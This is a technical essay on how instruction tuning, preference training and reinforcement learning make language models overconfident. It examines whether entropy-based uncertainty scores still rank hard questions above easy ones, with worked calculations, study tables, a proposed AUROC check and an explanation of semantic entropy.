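Base models are calibrated, which is surprising because nobody trains them to be. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain this through the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, the loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

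Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7, but the answer is right only 60% of the time. If we count only whether the top answer was right, the average loss is

$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 = 0.696 \text{ nats.}$$

Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. The reduction is small because the miscalibration is small. A model that gave the same answers a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 1.848, and lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce it by 1.175 nats. Correcting miscalibration therefore always reduces the loss, and a rule as simple as "when the confidence is 0.7, make it 0.6" is enough to do so.

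Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule of this kind can reduce its loss. They then assume, without proving it for language models, that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible, and related results for simpler cases support it.

How easy such a rule is to learn depends on what the model can predict before it answers. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make answers that mean "Paris" less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities of its first token, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The". To do this, it must be able to estimate from the question alone how likely it is to give an answer that means "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues show that when this information is available at each step, the adjustment takes only a little extra computation. Their theory therefore predicts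 calibration for base models that give short, direct answers, and no calibration for models that reason step by step, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

They tested this in more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of trivia questions and two of mathematical problems. For each question they sampled 50 answers, used another language model to group the free-text ones by meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

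Base models that reasoned step by step on the mathematical problems were also miscalibrated, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. On school-level problems, the most common of the 50 final answers was almost always right, yet it often made up well under 100% of the sample. For a team that scores questions by entropy, varied answers from a reasoning model therefore don't necessarily mean that a question is hard.

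In a more direct test of the mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. The model was better calibrated when its add-on predicted this distribution more accurately. This is a correlation across five model sizes and three answer styles on one dataset, but it is what the theory predicts.

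### What changes when training uses rewards

Post-training often replaces the pretraining loss with a reward. Suppose the model gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. On a group of questions, its top answer is right 60% of the time and its second answer is right the other 40%. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, it earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question. If it always gives the top answer, it earns 0.60. The reward is therefore highest when the model is completely certain of its top answer, even though that certainty would make the pretraining loss infinite.

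*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. The expected reward is a linear function of the probabilities of the possible outputs, so one way to maximise it is to put all the probability on a single correct output. A model could also divide its probability among several correct outputs for the same expected reward, so the paper's claim that every optimal solution uses a single output is slightly too strong. But the reward gives the model no incentive to divide its probability unless the developer adds a term that favours entropy.

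Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Huang and colleagues argue that the standard version puts no limit on how far apart the two can move, so longer training can keep pushing the probabilities towards certainty.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a more direct cause of overconfidence in how reward models score answers. They took pairs of identical answers and added a confidence score to each, between 7 and 10 for one copy and between 0 and 3 for the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when people had rejected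 the answer. A language model trained on these rewards can therefore increase its reward by expressing more confidence.

There is some evidence that this bias causes overconfidence. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to prefer low confidence on rejected answers, then used it to train Llama 3 8B. On mathematical word problems, the ECE was 6.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary reward model, and accuracy was 2.7 points higher. All these results concern confidence that the model states in words, so they don't show that reward models favour low-entropy token probabilities. The argument about rewards for correct answers gives a separate reason to expect such probabilities.

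### Which stage of tuning does the damage

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example replies using the same type of loss as pretraining. Preference training comes next. Some developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is right, for example in mathematics. If the loss explains calibration, supervised fine-tuning should harm calibration little and the later stages should do most of the harm, but researchers disagree about whether this is true.

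Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found nearly the reverse. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA 7B on example replies, and its calibration generally got worse with each pass through the data. Replies generated by another language model harmed calibration more than the more varied replies written by volunteers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then made no significant difference to calibration.

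The second finding is weaker than it looks. Zhu and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning with LoRA, which saves computing power by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Their own results showed that LoRA limits the damage from supervised fine-tuning, so it may well have limited the damage here too. The reinforcement learning also started from a model that was already miscalibrated.

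Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The supervised version stayed fairly close to the base model's calibration, while the DPO version was far off. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Qwen3 4B with identical training data. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, and both DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. However, the DPO pairs for mathematics and trivia in that experiment were unusual because the rejected answer was an empty string.

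In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) provide evidence that supervised fine-tuning does harm. They told models to choose at random with given probabilities, for example A 70% of the time and B 30%, and asked 200 times. They then measured the total variation distance between the results and the target, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. For Mistral 7B v0.3, the average distance rose from 0.20 in the base model to 0.45 in the tuned one. Public descriptions of the tuned model mention supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning from human feedback. More training alone doesn't explain the change. A Qwen2.5 model further pretrained on code scored 0.17, close to its base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.54.

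This test has no right answers, so it doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. A model told to say A 70% of the time fails the task if it always says A, but a model that always gives its most likely answer to a factual question may be doing what its users want. The results show that tuning concentrates probability on one output, but not how often that output is wrong.

Two families of open models show, stage by stage, how tuning makes a model overconfident. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, and Huang and colleagues tested Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B. The Tülu column below gives the share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated from Huang and colleagues' counts with the same 0.95 threshold as before.

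| Stage | Tülu 3: wrong answers among confident ones | OLMo-2: distance from the target probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4% | 0.24 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8% | 0.32 |
| After DPO | 12% | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 13% | 0.44 |

Both measures get worse at every stage. In OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning and DPO contribute about equally, and the last stage contributes less. The threshold in the Tülu figures applies to the mean token probability, so a three-token answer that just passes it has a probability of only 0.86 as a whole. Even a calibrated model could therefore get somewhat more than 5% of these answers wrong.

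Supervised fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Huang and colleagues also tested a Mistral 7B series with the same ancestry as the one Nakkiran and colleagues used. The supervised version made 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for the base model, mainly because it answered in full sentences, and less predictable words like "The" and "official" pulled its average probability below the 0.95 threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the counts were close, as Nakkiran and colleagues' result would suggest, with 1,473 for the supervised version and 1,341 for the base model. After DPO, confident errors at the 0.95 threshold rose to 655.

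The findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The loss argument for good calibration holds only for questions similar to the training data, and only if training stops before the model starts to overfit. Repeated passes over a narrow set of machine-written replies, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, could easily break both conditions. *Know When You're Wrong* appears to have met the first condition by training and testing on the same kinds of task. So the harm from supervised fine-tuning probably depends on the data and the length of training. Preference training more consistently made calibration worse, doing so in all of these comparisons except the one that used LoRA. A team can't infer much about a model's calibration from the fact that it had only supervised fine-tuning, and would do better to run the check.

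### Models trained to reason

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a standard way to improve a model's reasoning, rewards correct answers in almost exactly the way described above. Ma and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 8B on mathematical problems, then tested the model on competition questions. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. The part of ECE from overconfident bins rose from 0.31 to 0.36, even though the model had become more accurate. They define confidence as the probability of the entire output, but 0.88 seems much too high for a long mathematical solution, so the figure may refer to a shorter part of the output.

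Tuning can lower a model's ECE by making it more accurate, even as its confidence rises. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained an instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model to answer HotpotQA questions with a reward for correctness alone. Its ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38, while its accuracy rose from 16.4% to 61.7%. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, so its confidence rose from 0.95 to almost 1.00. On other tasks, where accuracy improved by only three points, the ECE stayed at 0.48.

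Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared the probabilities that a Qwen2.5 mathematics model gave its correct and incorrect solutions before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, the correct solutions generally had a higher average probability per token. Training raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. Jin and colleagues then repeated the training with an extra term that either encouraged or discouraged entropy. Discouraging entropy increased both the overconfidence and the narrowing, while encouraging it reduced them. The narrower gap is more worrying for ranking questions, because a uniform rise in confidence would not have changed their order.

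## Checking whether the entropy scores still separate hard items from easy ones

Tuning can lower a model's entropy on every question without changing how the questions rank, and a team can then keep using the scores to pick items to label. The size of the drop is well documented, but there is much less documentation of how it affects the ranking.

### How far entropy falls

Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on exam questions, news writing, story writing and other tasks. The tuned models typically had a branching factor (the effective number of plausible next tokens) two to five times lower, or 0.7 to 1.6 nats less entropy per token. At the start of an answer it could be ten times lower, dropping from about 12 tokens (2.48 nats) to 1.2 (0.18 nats).

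The fall isn't always this large. When Llama 3 70B reasoned through science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, its branching factor was 1.31 before tuning and 1.28 after. The base model's entropy was already low, partly because the lower temperature had greatly reduced it.

Yang and colleagues tested a publicly released series of models on story writing. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training lowered it to 2.17. Huang and colleagues report the average entropy of the first token on trivia questions for the Tülu 3 series. It fell from 3.63 in the base model to 2.82, then 2.15, and finally 1.94 in the fully tuned model. If those figures are in nats, the final value is equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens. So tuned models don't have low entropy everywhere, although some of this first-token entropy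 may well come from wording.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested three pairs of base and tuned models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where wording matters less. They divided each entropy by its maximum, so their scores run from 0 to 1. The average score fell after tuning in all nine comparisons, but by very different amounts. It fell from 0.430 to 0.131 for Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, but only from 0.188 to 0.173 for Llama 3.1 8B on easy science questions.

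Reinforcement learning can lower entropy further. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) tracked a small coding model during training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before GRPO, entropy was already between 0.12 and 0.25 nats per token, depending on how much supervised fine-tuning the model had received. It then fell by 24% to 64%. The drop was largest in the version with the most supervised fine-tuning, but the versions in between followed no steady pattern.

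Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics also lowered the entropy of the model's predictions of the words in the prompts, and did so more for mathematical prompts than for others. If answer entropy behaves the same way, mathematics questions in a mixed-subject pool would move down the ranking because they resemble the training data, whether or not the model had become better at answering them.

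### A lower average and a narrower spread

Liu and colleagues don't give figures for the width of the narrow band they complain about. Nearly all the results above are averages, which can fall even while the differences between items grow.

Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues report the spread of entropy scores for their task of classifying causal claims in medical abstracts. With four options, the maximum entropy is 1.39 nats.

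| Model | Mean entropy (nats) | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B (base) | 1.32 | 0.06 | 25.1% |
| Dolly 7B (Pythia 7B after tuning) | 0.91 | 0.19 | 24.0% |
| Pythia 12B (base) | 1.32 | 0.07 | 23.1% |
| Dolly 12B (Pythia 12B after tuning) | 0.53 | 0.28 | 21.2% |
| Qwen 7B (tuned) | 0.29 | 0.35 | 32.8% |

Tuning made the spread three to four times wider. The base models were almost guessing, so their entropies were all close to the maximum and could differ only slightly. The possible spread also shrinks as the mean approaches zero. With a mean of 0.05 nats, for example, the standard deviation could not exceed 0.26 and would usually be far smaller. The Qwen model's mean has moved part of the way toward zero. Its standard deviation is larger than its mean, which suggests that most questions score near zero and a minority score much higher.

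A wide spread in entropy is useful only if it reflects difficulty. Both Dolly models were about as accurate as random guessing, so their entropies could reflect little real knowledge. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues also gave each model several paraphrases of the same sentence and measured how much its answer probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was below 0.15 for the base models and above 1.0 for the Dolly models, so much of the extra spread probably came from the wording of the question.

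Token-averaged entropy has a different problem on long answers. In reasoning models, most tokens have almost no entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) finds that 80% of tokens fall below 0.672 nats in a sample of a million tokens from written-out reasoning. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) finds that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy add practically nothing to the total. The high-entropy tokens are mainly transitions between steps, so the average roughly measures the density of transitions. A model may well make more transitions on hard questions, but it may also make more on questions that simply have several parts.

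### What sharpening does to a ranking

A simple way to imitate the effect of tuning is to raise every probability to the power 2.5 and rescale them to add up to one. This is the same as sampling at temperature 0.4. The table shows the effect on three questions with two possible answers each. The last two columns give the chance that ten sampled answers are all the same, in which case an entropy computed from their frequencies is zero.

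| Top probability, before | Top probability, after | Entropy, before | Entropy, after | All ten agree, before | All ten agree, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 6% | 54% |
| 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 35% | 96% |

Sharpening leaves the questions in the same order of entropy, because with two options entropy depends only on the top probability, and sharpening never changes which question has the higher one. But the most uncertain question, which had about twice the entropy of the least uncertain one before sharpening, has about 22 times as much afterwards. If a team drew one of the three questions in proportion to entropy, the questions' chances of being drawn would go from 43%, 36% and 21% to 69%, 27% and 3%.

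With more options, even the order can change, as it did in the earlier example of a lower temperature. An even split between two answers stays at 0.69 nats because neither answer has a lead to increase. A question with 0.6 on one answer and 0.1 on each of four others falls from 1.23 nats to 0.24, from above the even split to well below it. The new order may not be worse, since a question with two strong candidates may be harder than one with a clear favourite and a few weak alternatives. But a team would now label different items, even though the model's ranking of the answers to each question is the same.

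Real tuning may not sharpen the probabilities equally for every question. Suppose two questions with two options each have top probabilities of 0.75 and 0.9, or odds of 3 to 1 and 9 to 1. If tuning cubes the odds for the harder question and raises those for the easier one to the power 1.5, both end up with odds of 27 to 1 and an entropy of 0.15 nats. If the harder question's exponent were more than twice the easier one's, the harder question would end up with the lower entropy.

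Sharpening, which raises probabilities to a power above one, can never increase a question's entropy. But Proskurina and colleagues compared entropies question by question on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, and found that entropy rose after tuning on about 5% of the questions for Qwen, 2% for Mistral and 19% for Llama. On those questions at least, tuning must have changed the model's relative preferences as well as any sharpening it did. Llama's accuracy on this benchmark also rose from 70.8% to 75.9%, so some of the reordering could reflect what the model had learned, which would improve the ranking.

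### When the order is enough

Selecting the 100 questions with the highest entropy requires only that the scores be in the right order. Thousands of questions tied near zero don't affect the selection, but any that the model answers wrong will never be selected. Splitting the pool into groups of equal size, such as fifths, also depends only on order, but the order has to be right throughout the pool.

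The actual entropy values matter when sampling in proportion to entropy, when using a fixed cut-off such as "label everything above 0.5 nats", and when dividing items into groups that cover equal ranges of entropy. Liu and colleagues found that such equal-width groups put too many items in the group nearest zero. The values matter most with LURE, because of its weights.

*Know When You're Wrong* shows how a fixed cut-off fails on a sharpened model. Qwen3 4B answered trivia questions, and a system looked up extra information whenever the model's confidence was below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions looked up from 25.0% to 30.6%, because few questions had a confidence between those values. The threshold therefore gave almost no control over how many questions the system flagged. After further supervised fine-tuning, the system flagged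 1.6% of questions at the lower threshold and 83.5% at the higher one. Ranking questions by confidence was useful even before this fine-tuning, since looking up information for the 25% of questions with the lowest confidence gave about half the improvement of doing so for all of them.

Small amounts of noise also matter more after sharpening. Two-option questions with top probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95 have entropies of 0.33 and 0.20 nats before sharpening, and 0.027 and 0.005 nats after it. If differences in phrasing add 0.05 nats to some answers and not to others, they can reverse the order of these two questions after sharpening but not before. Sharpening would probably reduce the noise too, but not necessarily by the same proportion as the gap.

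Tied scores limit how high AUROC can go. Suppose a team scores questions by the entropy of ten sampled answers, and the score is exactly zero for 90% of the questions the model gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. If the team draws one question from each group at random, both scores are zero 54% of the time, and AUROC counts each of those ties as half correct. Even if the wrongly answered question had the higher entropy in every pair of non-zero scores, the AUROC would be only 67%. This limit comes from the sampling as much as from the model, since the full token probabilities might still separate an entropy of 0.02 from one of 0.002. Liu and colleagues, who also drew ten answers per question, had enough scores of exactly zero to put them in a separate group.

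### Evidence that the ranking survives

Plaut and colleagues provide the best evidence that scores can still be useful when models are overconfident. They tested 14 chat models, most of them overconfident, on five sets of multiple-choice questions covering school science, academic subjects, common misconceptions, sentence completion and ambiguous pronouns. They used up to 6,000 questions from each set and two versions of the prompt. The score was the probability of the token that gave the model's answer. The table gives results for eight of the models, averaged over the five sets and both prompts.

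| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 57.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 71.2% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

Suppose a model gets 20% of a pool wrong and the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 55%, about 25% of the answers in the most uncertain tenth of the pool would be wrong. That share would rise to about 45% at an AUROC of 70% and about 72% at 85%. Scores from the best models in the table would therefore be very useful for finding errors, while those from the weakest would hardly help.

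Across the 14 models, AUROC rose with accuracy (correlation 0.83), but calibration error showed no clear relation to accuracy (correlation −0.21). Plaut and colleagues conclude that tuning distorts a model's uncertainty without erasing it, and that better models should rank their answers better even if their calibration doesn't improve. With only 14 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation between accuracy and calibration error. The strong correlation for AUROC is more secure, but it has exceptions. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, and their AUROCs differed by 16 points.

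Plaut and colleagues also let each model decline to answer when its probability fell below a threshold, which they chose using only 20 random labelled questions. This substantially improved the models' results when the scoring deducted one or two points for a wrong answer and nothing for a refusal.

Three things limit how far this applies to entropy scores on current models. First, the models tested are several generations old. Second, the score is the top probability, which ranks items in the same order as entropy only when there are two options. With four options and a top probability of 0.6, the entropy can range from 0.67 to 1.11 nats. Third, each answer is a single letter, so wording and length can't affect the score.

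*Know When You're Wrong* makes up for the first of these by testing five newer tuned models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families. On four classification tasks, where the score was again the probability of the chosen option, AUROC was between 68% and 86%, although ECE was as high as 0.36. Llama 3 8B and 70B had AUROCs in the same range in Plaut and colleagues' tests.

These figures depended heavily on whether the probabilities were rescaled to add up to one over the valid options. Rescaling raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 4B on yes-or-no reading questions from 46% to 79%, but made almost no difference for GLM-4 9B. A team that skips this step could easily conclude that a model's uncertainty is worthless when the problem is only in the calculation.

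Several comparisons suggest that the later stages of tuning do little further damage to the ranking. *Know When You're Wrong* trained Qwen3 4B further and averaged the AUROC over seven tasks. In three of them, the model generated a free answer, and the score was its probability of "Yes" when asked whether that answer was correct. The average was 80.6% before the extra training, 80.9% after GRPO and 78.5% after DPO. So after more reinforcement learning, the correct answer still had the higher confidence in about four out of five pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks raised the average to 87.9%. However, the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much that earlier round had damaged the ranking.

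*VERA* (2026) reports a similar result for models that judge other models' answers, with DPO after instruction tuning changing AUROC by at most 0.006. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) measured how much leaving out the most uncertain answers improved the quality of Llama 3 8B's output. Going from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning from human feedback caused no general loss, although the effect varied by task. The DPO version did worse. These results are consistent with the narrower gap that Jin and colleagues found between correct and incorrect solutions after reinforcement learning. Scores can still separate the two groups when the gap narrows a good deal, provided the variation within each group narrows too.

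Huang and colleagues report a much worse result. On trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 78% for base models and 51% for tuned ones, which is no better than chance. The figures appear in a passage about confident errors, 68% of which stayed the same when the researchers drew ten new answers to each question. It isn't clear whether the 51% covers all the questions or only the confident answers. If it covers only the confident answers, a low figure is almost inevitable, because nearly all the samples agree. *Know When You're Wrong* obtained AUROCs between 75% and 86% on TriviaQA, one of Huang and colleagues' two question sets, by asking tuned models whether their answers were correct. So either those models' judgments of their answers carried more information about errors than their sampled answers did, or the two tests covered different questions.

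### Where the ranking is weak: generated programs

Entropy scores separate right answers from wrong ones much less well when the answer is a whole program. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had four tuned code models with seven to eight billion parameters write programs, ran each program against tests, and checked how well 17 uncertainty scores separated passing programs from failing ones. On two benchmarks of short functions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, token entropy had an AUROC between 52% and 64%. The best of the 17 scores reached only 60% to 70%, and which score was best varied by setting. The entropy of the first token, measured before the model had written any code, did no better overall, at 47% to 70%.

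Scores that fall in a narrow range can still rank items usefully if the noise is small enough. On HumanEval+, the average token probability of CodeLlama's programs was 0.962 when they passed and 0.956 when they failed. The standard deviation within each group was only about 0.013, so the gap was nearly half as wide as the spread, and a closely related likelihood score had an AUROC of 67%. For OpenCoder on MBPP+, the averages were 0.924 and 0.922 with a standard deviation of about 0.026, and the AUROC was 52%.

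Rathnasuriya and Yang then kept only the programs with the lowest entropy or highest confidence. For QwenCoder on MBPP+, 79% of the lowest-entropy tenth of programs passed, compared with 65.9% of all programs. For OpenCoder, the same selection barely changed the pass rate.

On BigCodeBench, which has longer tasks that use many software libraries, the ranking was reversed for two models. CodeLlama passed 6.5% of the tasks and QwenCoder 8.2%, but none of the programs in their most certain tenth passed. With 114 programs in each group, chance alone would produce this less than once in a thousand tries. These models may have often failed in some uniform way, such as confidently writing an incomplete program. A team would have to read some of these confident failures to find out, but a rule that selects high-entropy examples would never include them.

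It isn't clear that tuning caused any of this. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared the base and tuned versions of two models on MBPP+. In both base models, entropy was no better than chance at separating failing programs from passing ones. Tuning OpenCoder cut the average entropy of its failing programs from 0.475 to 0.240, while the AUROC of entropy went from 49% to 52%, a change well within the margin of error. Tuning DeepSeek-Coder also lowered the entropy of its failing programs, but AUROC rose from 44% to 57%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 21 points for the increase.

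A more likely cause is that the score measures uncertainty about individual tokens, while the tests check whether the whole program works. In one of Rathnasuriya and Yang's examples, a failing program compares only neighbouring elements of a list where it should compare all pairs. Each token is an ordinary continuation of the one before. Averaging over hundreds of tokens then dilutes any uncertainty at the point where the model chose the wrong approach. Using only the least confident tenth of the tokens helped a little on HumanEval+, but not reliably elsewhere.

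### Running the check

The check requires a small random sample of labelled items and the entropy scores for the whole pool. In evaluation, the labels should record whether the target model is right, even when the scores come from a surrogate, because scores that rank the surrogate's mistakes very well can still fail to identify the target's. The team then computes the AUROC of the entropy scores, treating high entropy as a prediction of error.

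With 100 labels, 20 of them for wrong answers, the standard error of the AUROC is about seven percentage points. This is small enough to distinguish an AUROC of 80% from the chance level of 50%, but not an AUROC of 60%. With 400 labels, the standard error falls to about three and a half points. Because the labeled items are a random sample, they also give an unbiased first estimate of the error rate.

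The rest of the check needs no labels. The team finds the share of scores near zero, say below 0.01 nats, and the values at several percentiles. The average alone can hide a great deal, as in these invented results for two models on the same pool:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy (nats) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share below 0.01 nats | 5% | 70% |
| 25th percentile | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| Median | 0.14 | 0.002 |
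| 75th percentile | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 95th percentile | 0.60 | 1.15 |

The two models could have the same AUROC, and a team could use either to pick the 100 most uncertain questions. But if the team sampled questions in proportion to their entropy scores, a question at the 75th percentile would be about five times as likely to be chosen as one at the 25th with model A, and 500 times as likely with model B. For model B, the team should use ranks or equal-sized groups instead, or set a minimum score.

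The team should also count how many of the labelled errors have entropy scores near zero. If 10 of the 20 errors do, a rule that selects high-entropy examples will miss about half the errors in the pool, however well it ranks the rest. For a model like B, this count is a better measure of the damage from overconfidence than the AUROC.

Three more comparisons can show whether a good AUROC is misleading. The team can reword a few dozen questions and score them again to see how much the ranking depends on phrasing, which was a serious problem for the Dolly models. They can also compute the AUROC of answer length to see whether entropy adds anything to that much simpler score. If the pool mixes subjects, they should also compute AUROC within each subject, since a score that only separates law questions from arithmetic could have a high overall AUROC but be useless for choosing among the law questions.

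If the AUROC is near 50% on a sample large enough to trust, the entropy scores probably don't separate hard items from easy ones, and changing the estimator won't fix that. If the AUROC is high but selection still does no better than random choice, the problem is more likely the estimator or a task with little to gain. When the labels are for training, even a high AUROC is weaker evidence that selection will help, because labelling an item the model gets wrong doesn't always improve the model much.

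## Separating uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the answer

A model can have high entropy on a question it always gets right, because it has several ways to phrase the answer. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94 nats. But the first two mean the same thing, and merging them leaves two meanings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy over meanings, called semantic entropy, is only 0.33 nats.

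### Splitting entropy into meaning and wording

The rest of the 0.94 nats is uncertainty about wording. Each complete answer $s$ has one meaning $c$, so its probability is the probability of the meaning times the probability of that wording given the meaning:

$$p(s) = p(c)\, p(s \mid c)$$

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over all the answers the model could give leads to

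$$H(S) = H(C) + \sum_c p(c)\, H(S \mid c)$$

The left side is the sequence entropy. On the right are the semantic entropy and the average entropy of the wording within a meaning.

In the example, an answer that means Paris takes the short form five times out of nine and the longer form four times out of nine, so its wording has an entropy of 0.687 nats. "London" has only one wording, so its wording entropy is zero. The average wording entropy is therefore 0.9 × 0.687 = 0.618 nats, and adding the 0.325 nats of uncertainty about the answer gives the original 0.943. For the *Middlemarch* question, where George Eliot and Mary Ann Evans are the same person, the same calculation splits the 0.76 nats into 0.28 for uncertainty about the author and 0.48 for the choice of name.

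If uncertainty about wording adds the same amount to every question's entropy, the ranking stays the same, but sampling in proportion to entropy changes. Adding 0.6 nats turns scores of 0.1 and 0.5 into 0.7 and 1.1, so the second question is only 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as the first, instead of five times. The ranking changes when some questions allow more phrasings than others. A date can be written in only a few ways but an explanation in thousands, so sequence entropy tends to rank explanations near the top whether or not the model gets them right.

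### Wording in a token average

The identity holds for whole answers but not for token-averaged entropy. Answers differ in length, so dividing each one's total by its number of tokens gives the same uncertainty less weight in longer answers. A single token's distribution can also mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the answer, as when the first token might be "Paris", "It's" or "London".

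*Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity". Replacing "proposed" with "introduced" or "postulated" keeps the meaning, but replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes it. Token-averaged entropy gives the verb and the name equal weight. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) argues that many uncertainty methods treat all tokens as equally important and so misrepresent confidence in the answer as a whole.

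In a hypothetical example, two answers are each 40 tokens long, and 39 of the tokens in each have an entropy of 0.02 nats. In the first answer, the remaining token is a name, and the model is split about 71% to 29% between two people, which gives an entropy of 0.60 nats. The mean entropy is (39 × 0.02 + 0.60) / 40 = 0.0345 nats. In the second answer, the model is certain of the name, but the remaining token is a verb and the model is equally likely to use either of two, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. The mean entropy is (39 × 0.02 + 0.69) / 40 = 0.0368 nats. The second question therefore ranks as harder, even though the model has no doubt about the answer.

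One verb can have this much effect because the other tokens contribute so little. Their entropies total 0.78 nats, so the choice of verb makes up 47% of the second answer's score. If they had 0.5 nats each, as they might in a base model, their total would be 19.5 nats and the verb would make up about 3%. The score would be no better, since the name would also make up only about 3%. But when most tokens have almost no entropy, the ranking depends on the few with higher entropy, and it is useful only if those tokens determine the answer.

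Overconfidence can make the problem worse, because sharpening can reduce doubt about the answer while leaving doubt about the wording unchanged. Raising probabilities to the power 2.5, as in the earlier example, reduces the entropy of the 71–29 split between names from 0.60 to 0.32 nats, but an even split between two verbs stays at 0.69. Even if the other 39 tokens did not change, the first answer's mean entropy would fall to 0.027 nats while the second's stayed at 0.037.

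### Computing semantic entropy

Like sequence entropy, semantic entropy has to be estimated from a sample. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually about ten.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing in one group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to one. If the interface returns no probabilities, use each group's share of the sample.
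4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

The second step is the difficult one. Kuhn and colleagues use a natural language inference model, a fairly small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers go in the same group only if each follows from the other. "It launched on 1 October 1998" implies "It launched in 1998", but not the reverse, so they go in separate groups. Kuhn and colleagues first attach the question to each answer, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, and usually far fewer, since each new answer is compared with only one member of each existing group. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, the model's judgements matched theirs 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

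If ten answers all mean the same thing but the inference model mistakenly puts one in a separate group, the semantic entropy rises from zero to 0.33 nats. In a pool where most questions score zero, this would move an easy question well up the ranking.

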